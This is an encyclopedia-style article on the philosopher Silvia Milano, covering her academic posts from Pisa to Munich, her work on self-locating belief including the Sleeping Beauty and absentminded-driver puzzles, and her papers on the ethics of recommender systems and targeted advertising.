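# Silvia Milano: academic career and philosophical work

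## Education, posts and collaborators from Pisa to Munich

Silvia Milano is a philosopher at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) who works on epistemology and the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of her papers since 2020 are about recommender systems and other algorithms that sort people and information. Her doctorate was on the beliefs people hold about who, where and when they are.

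Epistemology is the study of knowledge and rational belief. Milano trained in formal epistemology, which uses probability and logic to study how degrees of belief, measured from 0 to 1, should change with new evidence. She now teaches social epistemology, the study of how people gain knowledge through one another.

A recommender system is an algorithm that chooses what to show a user by predicting what they will like or find useful, as when a streaming service picks the next video or a news feed orders its posts. In *Algorithmic Recommendations*, a lecture for PhilTech Talks, Milano questioned the now standard practice of treating recommendation as a prediction task and examined what it assumes about knowledge and value.

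### The post in Munich

Milano is Akademische Rätin (literally "academic councillor") in TUM's Chair of Philosophy and History of Science and Technology. The title has no exact English counterpart, but on her homepage she equates it with associate professor in the United States. That seems a fair guide to her seniority but a less accurate one to her duties. The entry *Akademischer Rat* in Academic Career Maps, a guide to university posts in different countries, places the rank among non-professorial staff, at the entry level of the higher civil service. Under Bavarian law (*Art. 72 Dienstrechtliche Stellung und Dienstaufgaben*, Gesetze Bayern), people at this rank teach and do research under the direction of a professor or head of unit, although the dean should give them independent duties where there is good reason.

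The rank exists in permanent and fixed-term forms. Under Gesetze Bayern's *Art. 73 Wissenschaftliche Mitarbeiterinnen und Mitarbeiter mit Weiterqualifizierungsaufgaben*, the fixed-term form lasts three years, and the university can extend it by up to three more. Its holders have "auf Zeit" ("for a time") after the title. Milano's profile at the Technical University of Munich has the title without this suffix. That suggests a permanent post, but only weakly, because people often drop the suffix.

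She is also Head of Research of the Ethical Data Initiative. The University of Exeter's *Ethical Data Initiative* page describes it as a non-partisan platform for discussing data ethics. The initiative's subjects include privacy, access to data and who controls it. Exeter coordinates it with the TUM Think Tank, which brings researchers together with policymakers and the public.

Many pages still list Milano at Exeter, including the University of Exeter's *Dr Silvia Milano* and her entry on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers. She moved to TUM between the end of March 2025 and March 2026. The Ethical Data Initiative's (2025) slides from its town hall meeting on 31 March 2025 list her at LMU Munich, the city's other large university, and a copy of her homepage from March 2026 lists the TUM post.

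The programme for a second meeting, the Technical University of Munich's *Ethical Data Initiative Townhall* (2025) on 28 November, lists Exeter beside the name of Stephan Guttinger, the other head of research, but no university beside Milano's. That would fit a move by the autumn of 2025, but it is weak evidence because two directors who were at Exeter in March are also listed without a university.

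### Pisa and London

Milano studied philosophy in Pisa. According to her *CV*, she received a master's degree with highest honours from the University of Pisa in 2009 and a diploma from the Scuola Normale Superiore in 2011. The Scuola Normale is a small, highly selective institution whose students take its courses alongside their degrees at the university. In 2013 Milano held a Confucius Institute scholarship at Chongqing University in China and began a doctorate at the London School of Economics (LSE).

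Her first supervisor at LSE was Christian List, who works on decision theory and how groups form judgments, and her second was Anna Mahtani, who works on probability and the philosophy of language. For the first three years Milano had a scholarship from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a British public funder, as part of an LSE project on "managing severe uncertainty", or how to decide when there is too little evidence to settle on precise probabilities. Grants from the Institute for Humane Studies and LSE's philosophy department funded later stages. From 2014 she also taught logic and introductory, moral and political philosophy as a graduate assistant.

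She completed the thesis, *De se beliefs and centred uncertainty*, in 2018. The examiners were Luc Bovens of the University of North Carolina and Robbie Williams of Leeds. The department gave her its 2017/18 Popper Prize for "Bayesian Beauty", a paper on the Sleeping Beauty problem, which is a puzzle about belief and memory loss.

While working on her doctorate, Milano was also a research assistant at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford from 2014 to 2016, on the project "Population Ethics: Theory and Practice". Population ethics asks how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, will exist. The philosopher Hilary Greaves oversaw the project, which began in October 2014 and was to run for three years, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *How Important Is Population Ethics?* (2014). The team wanted to know how far the theory could help with decisions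 on climate policy, healthcare priorities and global catastrophic risks. The Future of Humanity Institute credits the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, with supporting the project.

Little of this work appears in Milano's publications. The one clear example is a 2016 review, in the journal *Economics and Philosophy*, of David Boonin's book on the non-identity problem, the question of whether an act can wrong people who would never have existed without it.

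### Oxford, 2018 to 2021

Milano's first post after her doctorate was as a postdoctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, from 2018 to 2020. The institute is a University of Oxford department that studies the social effects of the internet and related technologies. Milano sat on its research ethics committee in her second year. Two groups there worked on the ethics of AI at the time, and she published with members of both, so readers easily confuse the two.

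The Digital Ethics Lab was the more philosophical of the two. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, directed it, and his deputy was Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher with a particular interest in cybersecurity. Mediatrends' *AI and the rise of filter bubbles. Why pluralism matters* mentions Taddeo's place on an expert task force on AI and cybersecurity at the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels. Milano wrote with Floridi and Taddeo on the ethics of recommender systems. She also edited *The 2019 Yearbook of the Digital Ethics Lab* (Springer, 2020) with Christopher Burr. The volume was meant to show where digital ethics was heading, and it covers cyber conflict, the human traits people read into AI, digital tools for mental healthcare, and the handling of data about asylum seekers.

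The Governance of Emerging Technologies programme is closer to law. Its leading figures are Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist, and Sandra Wachter, a lawyer. One of its projects sought to establish what a "right to reasonable inferences" would require in Europe. The right is meant to protect people against invasive or discriminatory automated decisions in advertising and finance. A University of Oxford feature on Mittelstadt describes the team as asking what the law now requires of a new technology, and then whether being legal is enough.

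According to her staff profile at the Oxford Internet Institute, Milano worked in this second programme as a postdoctoral researcher in AI ethics. The author's note to her article on targeted advertising also describes her as working with Mittelstadt. The Yearbook and the joint papers link her to the Digital Ethics Lab as well. Her CV lists the institute as her employer, without naming either group.

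Milano spoke on both formal epistemology and AI ethics during these years, according to the list of talks in her *News & Events*. She presented "Bayesian Beauty" at least six times in 2018, from Konstanz to Seattle. In March 2019 she gave a talk at LSE on what makes a good recommendation, and in April she presented "Bayesian Beauty" again in Munich. That summer she spoke on recommender systems in Oxford and Cambridge, and on a rule for updating beliefs in Ancona. She was still lecturing on self-locating belief in June 2020, but nearly all her talks in 2021 were about algorithms.

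In 2019 Milano became William Golding Junior Research Fellow at Brasenose College, Oxford. Junior research fellowships give early-career researchers time for independent work and are often held alongside another post in the university. Milano combined hers with her job at the Oxford Internet Institute and then, from 2020, with a research fellowship in the philosophy of AI at the Future of Humanity Institute, where she had been an assistant six years earlier.

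Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. The *FHI Final Report* describes it as a multidisciplinary group that included philosophers, computer scientists and mathematicians. The institute studied large questions about humanity's prospects, including the risks of advanced AI, and closed in April 2024.

Sources disagree about when Milano left the fellowship. LMU Munich's *Dr. Silvia Milano* dates it from 2020 to 2022, but her own CV lists 2020 to 2021, which is the better date. MINT's *Silvia Milano*, a profile from a research group she was affiliated with, also gives 2021 and specifies December. A later summary could easily have listed an end date of December 2021 as 2022.

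### Exeter and the way to TUM

Milano next went to the University of Exeter as Lecturer in Philosophy of Data and Data Ethics, and later became Senior Lecturer. She taught a module on data governance and ethics. She also joined Egenis, a centre for the study of the life sciences where philosophers, historians and social scientists examine how research works in practice. Her specialism in algorithms suited the centre because the handling of data had become one of its main subjects under Sabina Leonelli, its director from 2013 to 2024. Leonelli is a philosopher of science whose book *Data-Centric Biology* won the Lakatos Award, a major prize in that field.

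Milano, Elliot Jones and Catherine Miller wrote a report on recommendation systems in public service media, which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British data and AI research body, published in November 2022. It covers how public broadcasters try to design recommendations that serve their mission to inform and educate as well as entertain.

From 2023 to 2025 Milano held a Humboldt Fellowship for Experienced Researchers, which funded an 18-month stay at the Munich Centre for Mathematical Philosophy at LMU Munich. Her project there was a philosophical account of recommender systems, although the centre specialises in her first field, the application of logic and mathematics to philosophical problems. The stay also reunited her with List, who had moved from LSE to LMU and become one of the centre's directors. She remained Senior Lecturer at Exeter during the fellowship, which is why profiles from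 this period give two universities.

Meanwhile Leonelli had left Exeter for the Technical University of Munich (TUM), whose *Prof. Dr. Sabina Leonelli* dates her appointment to September 2024. She holds the chair in which Milano now works, directs the Ethical Data Initiative and, according to Metascience's *Sabina Leonelli*, keeps an honorary professorship at Exeter. Their working relationship began in England, and they published together in 2023, before either joined TUM. Milano teaches master's courses at TUM on the philosophy of information, social epistemology and the philosophy of decision-making systems.

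### Collaborators

Milano wrote the thesis and "Bayesian Beauty" alone, but most of her papers on AI have co-authors, few of whom are formal epistemologists. For the paper on targeted advertising, Mittelstadt and Wachter contributed expertise in ethics and law, and the computer scientist Chris Russell contributed expertise in machine learning. Russell had already worked with both of them on explaining automated decisions to the people they affect.

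Carina Prunkl, Milano's co-author on algorithmic profiling, has degrees in physics from Berlin and a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford, where she later worked at the Institute for Ethics in AI. She and Milano began working together while Milano was at Oxford. They presented their argument at a symposium in Surrey in February 2021, and the paper appeared in a 2025 issue of *Philosophical Studies*.

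Milano wrote the 2023 paper on language models in universities with Leonelli and Joshua McGrane, whose field is educational measurement, the design of tests and the interpretation of their results. In 2024, during her fellowship at LMU, she published a paper on AI assistants with Sven Nyholm, a philosopher there who specialises in the ethics of AI and robots.

Andrés Perea is the exception, a collaborator on Milano's formal work. He is a game theorist at Maastricht University who works on epistemic game theory, the study of what players believe about one another's choices and reasoning. Milano gave a talk in December 2019 at EPICENTER, the Maastricht research centre for that field, and their joint paper on rational decision under memory loss came out in 2024.

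She has also worked with a larger group of computer scientists. The computer science bibliography dblp, on its page *Silvia Milano*, lists her as the last of ten authors on a 2024 survey of recommender systems that use generative models, the kind of AI that produces new text or images.

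## Doctoral and later work on self-locating belief

Self-locating beliefs, or *de se* beliefs (Latin for "about oneself"), concern who, where or when one is, such as the belief that it is now four o'clock. In her thesis and two later papers, Milano examines what such beliefs are about and whether the ordinary rules of probability apply to them.

### The thesis

*De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty* (Milano 2018) starts from a story by the philosopher John Perry. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was that shopper. It is hard to say what he learned. He already knew that somebody was making a mess. Even believing that John Perry was making a mess would not have led him to check his own cart, unless he also believed that he was John Perry.

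On a standard view, the content of a belief is a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. To believe that London has eight million inhabitants is to believe that the actual world is one of those where it does. A possible world does not specify which person in it is the believer. David Lewis therefore used centred worlds, which are possible worlds with a marked position, such as a person at a time. The content of "I am the messy shopper" is the set of centred worlds whose marked person is making a mess.

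Milano finds two kinds of uncertainty in Perry's story. Suppose there are three shoppers, Perry, Smith and Jones. Perry may know who he is and wonder which of the three is spilling sugar, and so he is choosing between three worlds. Or he may know that the man named Perry is spilling it, but not which of the three men he is. Then there is only one world, with three possible positions in it. Milano calls reasoning from one's surroundings to the world the "cartographer" mode. She calls reasoning from facts about the world to one's own position the "pathfinder" mode, which a hiker at a fork uses when comparing the view with a map. Milano thinks a good account of self-locating belief should allow both modes.

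Milano's main target is Robert Stalnaker, who uses centred worlds to describe a believer's state of mind but, unlike Lewis, holds that the content of every belief is an ordinary set of possible worlds. He adds a condition, Propositionality, which says that anyone unsure of their position is also unsure which world is actual. Suppose a hiker cannot tell which of two forks he has reached. On Stalnaker's view, a complete map would also mark where this hiker is standing, so there is something about the world that the hiker does not know. The view is attractive because it leaves belief contents and the usual rules for revising beliefs unchanged.

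There are other alternatives besides Stalnaker's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) treats Lewis's and Perry's proposals as the two most prominent. Milano spends less time on accounts that give up possible worlds altogether, partly because she needs probabilities later and they are easy to define over centred worlds.

One of Milano's objections to Stalnaker comes from Clas Weber. In the example, Emily wakes in the night and thinks that the same noise might wake her twice and that she might forget the first time. The two awakenings belong to the same world and feel exactly alike, so it is hard to see how she could rule out one and not the other. Stalnaker replied that Propositionality is a starting assumption of his view and needs no proof. Milano points out that this reply does little to address the example.

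More generally, she objects that Propositionality fits badly with Stalnaker's own view that self-locating beliefs do not follow from objective facts. In his example, Albert is in the kitchen and Boris is in the basement. They know the same facts about the house, but only Albert believes "I am in the kitchen". Boris needs a linking belief such as "I am Boris" to infer "I am in the basement" from "Boris is in the basement". That link must itself be self-locating, and on Stalnaker's view it must also be certain, even though people can forget their own names.

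Stalnaker's candidate for the link is "I am thinking this thought", which nobody can doubt while thinking it. Milano replies with a dilemma. If "this thought" means whatever one is thinking at the moment, its reference changes during the inference it is supposed to support. If it refers permanently to one particular thought, the thinker can later misremember whose thought it was. This objection seems strong when reasoning takes time, and weaker when someone takes in the whole inference at once.

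Lewis's account has its own problem, which concerns conditionalization, the Bayesian rule that after learning E, your probability for A should equal your earlier probability for A given E. The rule can never undo a certainty or raise a probability from zero. Yet a sensible person who is certain on Sunday that it is Sunday will be certain on Monday that it is not. Most writers have concluded that self-locating beliefs need a different rule, or at least an extra one. Milano argues that conditionalization extends naturally to these beliefs, and she uses the Sleeping Beauty problem as her test case.

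### Sleeping Beauty

Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they wake her on day 1 only; if Tails, on both days. After each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed Heads?

Adam Elga, who brought the puzzle into philosophy in 2000, answered 1/3. Lewis answered 1/2, because the coin is fair and Beauty always knew she would wake at least once. The two camps are known as thirders and halfers. Milano's *Bayesian Beauty*, published online in *Erkenntnis* in 2020, derives both answers from one model and defends 1/3.

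The model has four states, one for each combination of coin and day. The probability that it is day 1 is α given Heads and β given Tails. The coin is fair, so the two Heads states have a total probability of 1/2, as do the two Tails states.

| State | Prior probability | Thirder (α = 1/2, β = 1/2) | Lewis (α = 1, β = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, day 1, awake | α/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Heads, day 2, asleep | (1 − α)/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
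| Tails, day 1, awake | β/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Tails, day 2, awake | (1 − β)/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

When Beauty wakes, she can rule out the state in which she is asleep. The other three have a total probability of (1 + α)/2, of which Heads has α/2. Dividing one by the other gives

P(Heads | awake) = α/(1 + α).

So β makes no difference to the original question. If α = 1/2 the answer is 1/3, and if α = 1 it is Lewis's 1/2.

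β does matter if the researchers then tell Beauty that it is day 1. Her probability for Heads becomes α/(α + β), which is 1/2 for the thirder and 2/3 for Lewis. The thirder's answer looks right, since the researchers wake her on day 1 however the coin lands. Lewis admitted that 2/3 was odd, and suggested that Beauty had received evidence about the future.

Milano sets α at 1/2 because Beauty has no reason, before learning anything else, to favour one day of the experiment over the other. She also argues that Lewis's choice of α = 1 conflicts with the set-up, because it makes the probability that Beauty is awake, given that it is day 2, equal to 1. That probability should be 1/2, since she wakes on day 2 only if the coin lands Tails.

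That is a good argument if "today" can be any day of the experiment. A halfer can reply that "today" covers only days on which Beauty is conscious, so it is no surprise that she is awake. The two sides would still disagree about which days to count, but both could keep conditionalization.

Elga, by contrast, thought that Beauty's probability for Heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3 although she learns nothing new, and that conditionalization therefore does not always apply. Milano answers that Beauty is certain to wake on day 1, but on waking she learns only that she is awake today, not that it is day 1. With α = 1/2, the prior probability that she is awake today is 3/4, so learning this counts as evidence, and ordinary conditionalization lowers her probability for Heads from 1/2 to 1/3.

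Milano calls the sleeping state "blind" because Beauty can never notice that she is in it. This raises an obvious worry about whether the state can be a real possibility for her. In reply, Milano compares Beauty to a traveller buying insurance, who gives some probability to dying in a crash but could never learn of having died. She also points out that a state can be included in the model and still have zero probability, which is what Lewis's answer requires. Including the sleeping state therefore does not settle the question in favour of thirders.

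A related worry is that before the experiment Beauty knows it is neither day 1 nor day 2, so it is unclear how she can have prior probabilities for either. Milano answers that people routinely form expectations about later moments. For example, someone packing for Vienna can judge how likely it is to be chilly on the day they arrive, although they cannot yet observe "it is chilly today". She proposes that Beauty's priors are likewise conditional on different times.

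Joel Pust had objected to a similar argument by Terence Horgan, in which Beauty also rules out one of four possibilities on waking. Pust argued that conditionalizing at a single time makes no sense here, because Beauty is already awake whenever she considers the matter, so she can never treat "I am awake now" as uncertain and then learn it. The insurance example does not fully answer this objection. It shows that Beauty can expect, in advance, that she may sleep through day 2, which nobody denies. The figure of 3/4 also requires her to spread her probability over the two days as if either could be today.

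Lennart Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, proposes a way to avoid this objection. In his version, Beauty has a lucid dream on each day, so she is conscious on both days however the coin lands. She can then wonder whether she is about to wake, and being woken gives her new information in the ordinary sense. Ackermans derives 1/3 using conditionalization, the principle of indifference, and the principle that one's confidence should match known chances, all steps he thinks should be uncontroversial. The argument seems to avoid Pust's objection, although a halfer could still deny that adding the dreams leaves the original problem unchanged.

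In *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2025) starts from Beauty's memory loss. If the coin lands Tails, she cannot keep what she learned on the first day, so she is bound to break the rules that an ideal reasoner would follow over time. Schwarz asks which way of updating does best in expectation, given that limitation. This disagreement with Milano is deeper than the one about α, because in her account Beauty always follows the standard rule, while in his she cannot and needs a fallback.

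Milano also has to explain an apparent failure of Reflection, Bas van Fraassen's principle that if you know what your future probability for something will be, you should have that probability now. Before the experiment, Beauty's probability for Heads is 1/2, yet she knows it will be 1/3 when she wakes on day 1. Milano argues that Reflection does not apply when you will not know that the future moment has arrived and knowing it would change your probability. On day 1, Beauty does not know what day it is, and finding out would change her probability from 1/3 to 1/2. Lewis's Beauty does not know the day either, and finding out would change her probability from 1/2 to 2/3. So Reflection does not explain why halfers keep the same probability throughout.

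The last part of the paper is about Dutch books, sets of bets that each look fair to a person but together guarantee a loss. Lewis proved that anyone who plans to update their beliefs other than by conditionalization is open to one. On Milano's account, thirders do conditionalize, which would explain why nobody has found a genuine Dutch book against them.

Halfers also conditionalize, but there is a Dutch book against them. Before the experiment, a bookie offers Beauty a bet that pays £15 on Tails and costs £15 on Heads. At each waking, the bookie offers another bet, which pays £10 on Heads and costs £10 on Tails. A halfer considers all these bets fair. If the coin lands Heads, she loses £15 and wins £10. If it lands Tails, she wins £15 but loses £10 at each of her two wakings. She loses £5 either way.

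Milano replies that Lewis's proof covers bets at two times, before and after learning something, while this scheme needs a third bet that exists only if the coin lands Tails. The proof therefore stands. She concludes that conditionalization is necessary for avoiding Dutch books but not sufficient when the number of bets can vary. She also suggests that repeated bets may not test belief alone, because Beauty has to think about what she will do at other wakings. Her verdict on halfing is fairly mild. Her next paper on the subject relies much more heavily on repeated bets.

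### The absentminded driver

*Rational updating at the crossroads* (Milano and Perea 2024) takes up a puzzle that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A man is driving home on a highway with two exits. The first leads to a scary road, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he ends up at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and at the second he cannot remember whether he has already passed the first. Unlike Beauty, he has to act, and what he does affects which exit he is likely to be at.

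Since he cannot tell the exits apart, he can only plan to continue with the same probability π at each. He then reaches the motel with probability π², home with probability π(1 − π), and the scary road with probability 1 − π. The expected value of the plan is

π² + 4π(1 − π) = 4π − 3π²,

which is highest at π = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

Suppose the driver plans to continue with probability 2/3. When he sees an exit, it seems reasonable for him to think that he is at the first exit with probability 0.6 and at the second with probability 0.4. Leaving now would be worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, while driving past every exit would be worth 1. He is tempted to drop his plan, although he apparently knew everything relevant before he set out.

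Milano and Perea offer two models. In the first, the driver doesn't know at which exits he will be absentminded, meaning that he drives past without noticing. It could be neither exit, only the first, only the second, or both. Planning to leave gets him home only if he misses the first exit and notices the second. When he sees an exit, he can rule out being absentminded at both, but his plan would have made no difference in that case, so his best choice stays the same. This removes the conflict, but only by changing the story, because the original driver knows that he will forget.

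The second model keeps the original story and treats the driver much as Milano treated Beauty. It combines the three destinations with two time periods to give six centred states, and splits the probability of each destination equally between the periods. When the driver sees an exit, he can rule out exactly one state: the one where it is already the second period and he is on the scary road. That state has a prior probability of (1 − π)/2, so the remaining five add up to (1 + π)/2. His updated probabilities are

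- motel: 2π²/(1 + π)
- home: 2π(1 − π)/(1 + π)
- scary road: (1 − π)/(1 + π)

The motel and home have gained weight because each still has two states in play, against one for the scary road. The expected value is now

(2π² + 8π(1 − π))/(1 + π) = (8π − 6π²)/(1 + π).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 3π² + 6π − 4 = 0, whose positive solution is π = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. So once the driver is on the highway, he should be more willing to leave it than he planned.

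Milano and Perea support this way of updating with a betting argument. The driver bets once before the trip and again at every exit, so he makes the second bet twice if he ends up at home or at the motel. They prove that such bets can guarantee him a loss unless his odds on reaching one of those two places double when he sees an exit, as they do in the model.

For example, suppose a driver plans to continue with probability 2/3 and still assigns probability 2/3 to reaching home or the motel when he sees an exit. Before leaving, he accepts a bet that pays 9 if he reaches either one and costs 12 if he does not. At each exit he accepts a second bet, which costs 5 if he reaches either one and pays 11 if he does not. Both bets have a positive expected value for him, but he loses 1 either way. If he reaches home or the motel, he wins 9 and loses 5 at each of two exits. If he ends up on the scary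 road, he loses 12 and wins 11. A driver who updates as Milano and Perea recommend has a probability of 4/5 at the exit and turns the second bet down.

The theorem is about beliefs, so a driver who must follow the 2/3 plan still meets its condition if he raises his probability to 4/5 at the exit. The betting argument alone therefore does not rule out 2/3 as a plan. Milano and Perea reach 0.53 by combining the updated beliefs with the requirement that the driver choose the best option at the exit given those beliefs. They claim that committing to 2/3 would expose him to a sure loss, but this does not seem to follow from what they prove.

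The driver can get back to 2/3 by giving a prior probability of zero to the blind state, in which he is already on the scary road. Lewis makes the same move in the Sleeping Beauty problem, and such a driver still conditionalizes. Milano and Perea reject this move because it allows a Dutch book with repeated bets. Their reason is also in some tension with "Bayesian Beauty", where Milano treated that kind of evidence more cautiously when it counted against halfers. Schwarz (2008) had already connected the two puzzles in *The Absentminded Driver*, arguing that the driver's paradox depends on the thirder answer and disappears for halfers.

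Other writers keep the 2/3 plan by treating the driver at each exit as a separate decision-maker who takes the choice at the other exit as fixed. With the 0.6 and 0.4 probabilities above, continuing and leaving are then both worth 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Milano and Perea find this artificial because the same person reasons in the same way at both exits, so if he changed his mind at one, he would presumably change it at the other.

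They still call their own solution time consistent, even though the driver plans on 2/3 and then chooses 0.53. His choice changes because he gains evidence when he sees an exit, which rules out a state that was possible before. As in Beauty's case, Reflection does not require him to adopt his later view in advance, because he will not know when he has reached the first exit, and knowing it would change his choice. They recommend 2/3 if he has to fix his choice before leaving, which they compare to being a passenger, and 0.53 if he can choose on the road. He has no rational way to commit himself beforehand, because he would regret 2/3 at the exit and cannot justify 0.53 before he sets out.

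This is consistency in a rather weak sense. The driver's beliefs fit together, but he can predict before every trip that he will depart from his best plan. Continuing with probability 0.53 earns him an average of about 1.28 per trip, compared with 1.33 for the plan he made at the start.

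## Oxford work on recommender systems and targeted advertising

While at Oxford, Milano wrote two papers on the ethics of recommender systems with Taddeo and Floridi, and one on targeted advertising with Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell. All three papers argue that looking at one user at a time misses many of the ethical issues.

### A survey of ethical problems

*Recommender systems and their ethical challenges* appeared in *AI & Society* in 2020. Research on the subject was then scattered across several disciplines, and companies kept the details of their systems secret. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi searched five databases by keyword and got 533 results, 417 of them from Google Scholar. After removing duplicates and irrelevant entries, they read the remaining 50 more closely, followed up citations and ended with 37 works. The survey therefore covers the concerns raised in a small literature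 and provides little evidence of how common each harm is. Google UK was one of the funders, although Milano and her co-authors criticise YouTube, which Google owns, for promoting biased content to keep people watching.

The authors classify problems in two ways. A system can reduce someone's utility, meaning that it leaves them worse off, or it can violate their rights. It can also do either of these immediately or only expose the person to a risk. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, the sequel to the survey, give an example of each combination:

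| | Immediate harm | Exposure to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Inaccurate recommendations | A/B testing |
| Rights | Unfair treatment | Leaks of sensitive information |

In A/B testing, a company shows different versions of an algorithm to different groups of users and compares their reactions, so some people may get a worse version without knowing it. Milano and her co-authors count exposure to risk as a wrong even if nothing bad happens, just as a negligent doctor wrongs a patient who recovers anyway.

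"Recommender Systems and Their Ethical Challenges" classifies privacy mainly as a matter of exposure to risk, on the grounds that the chief danger is later misuse of the data. This seems too narrow, because a company that collects personal data without consent arguably violates a right immediately, whatever happens to the data afterwards.

The survey groups the literature into six areas of concern: inappropriate content, privacy, autonomy and personal identity, opacity, fairness, and social effects. To limit inappropriate content, researchers had proposed filters based on a region's cultural norms or on each user's own values. The survey warns that a government could use such a filter to keep political material from its citizens.

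Privacy problems can arise when companies collect data, store it or draw inferences from it. A further problem comes from collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of similar people. Such a system can build a fairly accurate profile of someone who has shared very little data if enough other people have shared a lot.

Opacity is hard to fix because explaining a recommendation can change the behaviour it is based on. If a shop tells customers that it recommends an item because the item is popular, more of them may buy it, and the system will then recommend it more. Fairness problems often begin with the data. Some systems assume that ratings are missing at random, when social factors affect which items people rate. The social effects include news feeds that shield people from opposing views, and small groups of very active users who can push an item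 into many other people's recommendations.

The discussion of autonomy, a person's ability to make their own choices, distinguishes more degrees of influence. At its most benign, a system removes irrelevant options and makes it easier to choose. Persuasion and nudging (presenting options in a way that makes one choice more likely, without taking the others away) are more questionable, and manipulation and coercion are the most serious.

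The paper does not provide a test for where help ends and manipulation begins, and it later describes every recommendation as a nudge. If so, even helpful filtering is nudging, and it must differ from manipulation in some other way, perhaps in whose interests the nudge serves or whether the user could find out about it.

They borrow a comparison from the anthropologist Nick Seaver, who likens recommender systems to traps. A trapper has to understand how an animal behaves, because the animal walks in by itself. Similarly, a service designed to keep people watching works through their own choices, so it can exploit their autonomy without forcing them to do anything. Milano and her co-authors conclude that people should ask how to make these traps work for them, since they can hardly expect to escape.

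Personal identity is relevant because people understand themselves partly through the categories others put them in. Someone might recognise and accept the category "dog owner", but "bought a novelty sweater" means little to most people, even though it may be a useful predictor for an algorithm. Users might therefore be unable to connect their profiles with their lives, even if they could see them. The profiles also keep changing as other people use the system.

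One proposal discussed in the survey would let users decide how a system uses their data, adjust its filters and opt out of experiments. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi object that this may make users responsible for protecting themselves without giving them the means to do it. People who understand the technology would be better protected than those who do not. The settings can also reveal sensitive information. Blocking a type of content may indicate that a person finds it distressing, and strict privacy settings may suggest that a person has something to hide.

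Even an expert who chose every setting perfectly could not stop a collaborative filtering system from drawing inferences about them from other people's data. This is a better reason to doubt user controls than the burden they impose, because good design could reduce that burden.

In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) is more hopeful about controls. Brown is interested in second-order desires, which are desires about what to want, such as a smoker's desire to stop wanting cigarettes. Recommender systems learn mostly from behaviour, which is a poor guide to such desires. Brown reproduces a simplified ranking formula that gives the probability that a user will share a post ten times the weight of the probability that they will like it. The formula also penalises clickbait and low-quality news, but it has no term for whether the user would want to want the post. Brown therefore favours systems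 that users can control and that explain their recommendations.

The two views are partly compatible. Controls may help people who have decided to change what they see but be a poor safeguard for those who do not know they need one. Machidon (2025), in *Beyond Algorethics*, cites the survey on opacity and accountability and argues that technical fixes are inadequate without regulation and education. Education alone would not fully answer the survey's objection, because protection would still depend on how much each user had learned.

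### Four groups with a stake

Most of the works in the survey judged recommendations from the recipient's point of view. In their second paper, published in *The Information Society* in 2021, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi sought to fill this gap with an approach that computer scientists had proposed in 2017, in which a recommender system serves several groups with different interests.

Milano and colleagues identify four groups. Users receive the recommendations. Providers supply the items, as hotels do on a booking site. The system is the platform, which has an interest in staying in business. Society includes everyone affected indirectly, for example when misinformation about vaccines spreads and fewer people get vaccinated. The introduction to the preprint refers to five categories, but this is probably a mistake. Fabbri (2023), in *Social Influence for Societal Interest*, cites the published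 version and also counts four.

The groups' interests can easily conflict, as the authors show with the music service Spotify. In the royalty system they describe, Spotify pools subscription money and divides it among artists according to their share of all plays. Suppose there are only two subscribers, who pay £10 each, and ignore the company's own cut. Ana plays 10 songs by a folk band and Ben plays 90 by a pop star. The band has a tenth of the plays, so it gets £2 and the star gets £18, even though Ana paid £10 and listened only to the band.

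If the recommender system replaces 10 of Ben's pop songs with songs by the band, the band's income doubles to £4 and the star's falls to £16. Ben may discover something new, but he will probably enjoy those songs less. A track counted as played after 30 seconds, so the band would earn the money even if he stopped every song soon after that. Society may benefit if more niche music survives.

The company still collects £20, but it has reasons not to change Ben's listening habits. He might cancel his subscription if he gets bored, and Milano and colleagues suggest that listeners with predictable tastes are more valuable for advertising. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) point out in *De-centering the (Traditional) User* that Spotify acknowledges that commercial considerations may influence its recommendations.

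The model shows who gains and who loses, but it gives no way to weigh Ben's enjoyment against £2 for the band. Milano and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the interests of different groups is difficult, but reply that designs focused on users merely hide the problem. Online shops, for instance, often promote unpopular products to clear their stock. This looks like a bias in the system if user satisfaction is the only goal, whereas counting the shop's interests too lets people discuss openly how much weight those interests deserve.

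Milano and her co-authors place this approach within neoclassical welfare economics, which usually treats people's welfare as the satisfaction of their preferences and infers those preferences from their choices. Recommender systems similarly use clicks and purchases as signs of what is good for a user. Milano and her co-authors adopt a consequentialist framework, which judges actions by their results, because designers find it easier to implement. They say that this is not an endorsement, but it means they set aside the bottom row of their table, on rights, where the survey had put privacy, autonomy and fairness.

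Milano and her co-authors consider several objections to the approach. One is that the "user" in the system may not be a real person. If a family shares a Netflix account, the system may satisfy the preferences of an average viewer who does not exist. Another is that a system built around individual shoppers will ignore effects that matter collectively, such as packaging waste. They answer that both problems affect user-centred systems too.

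It is also impossible to trace everyone a recommendation might affect. A popular song, for example, can influence fashion and, through it, the wider culture. The authors recommend drawing a boundary, justifying it and leaving it open to criticism, as economists and applied ethicists already do.

The objections about preferences are harder to answer. People's choices can be mistaken or inconsistent, as when someone who cares about their health keeps choosing sugary snacks. Choices also depend on how options are presented, which recommender systems control. A system could even create the preferences it satisfies, for example by leading people to want whatever is cheapest to supply, and still do well by its own measure.

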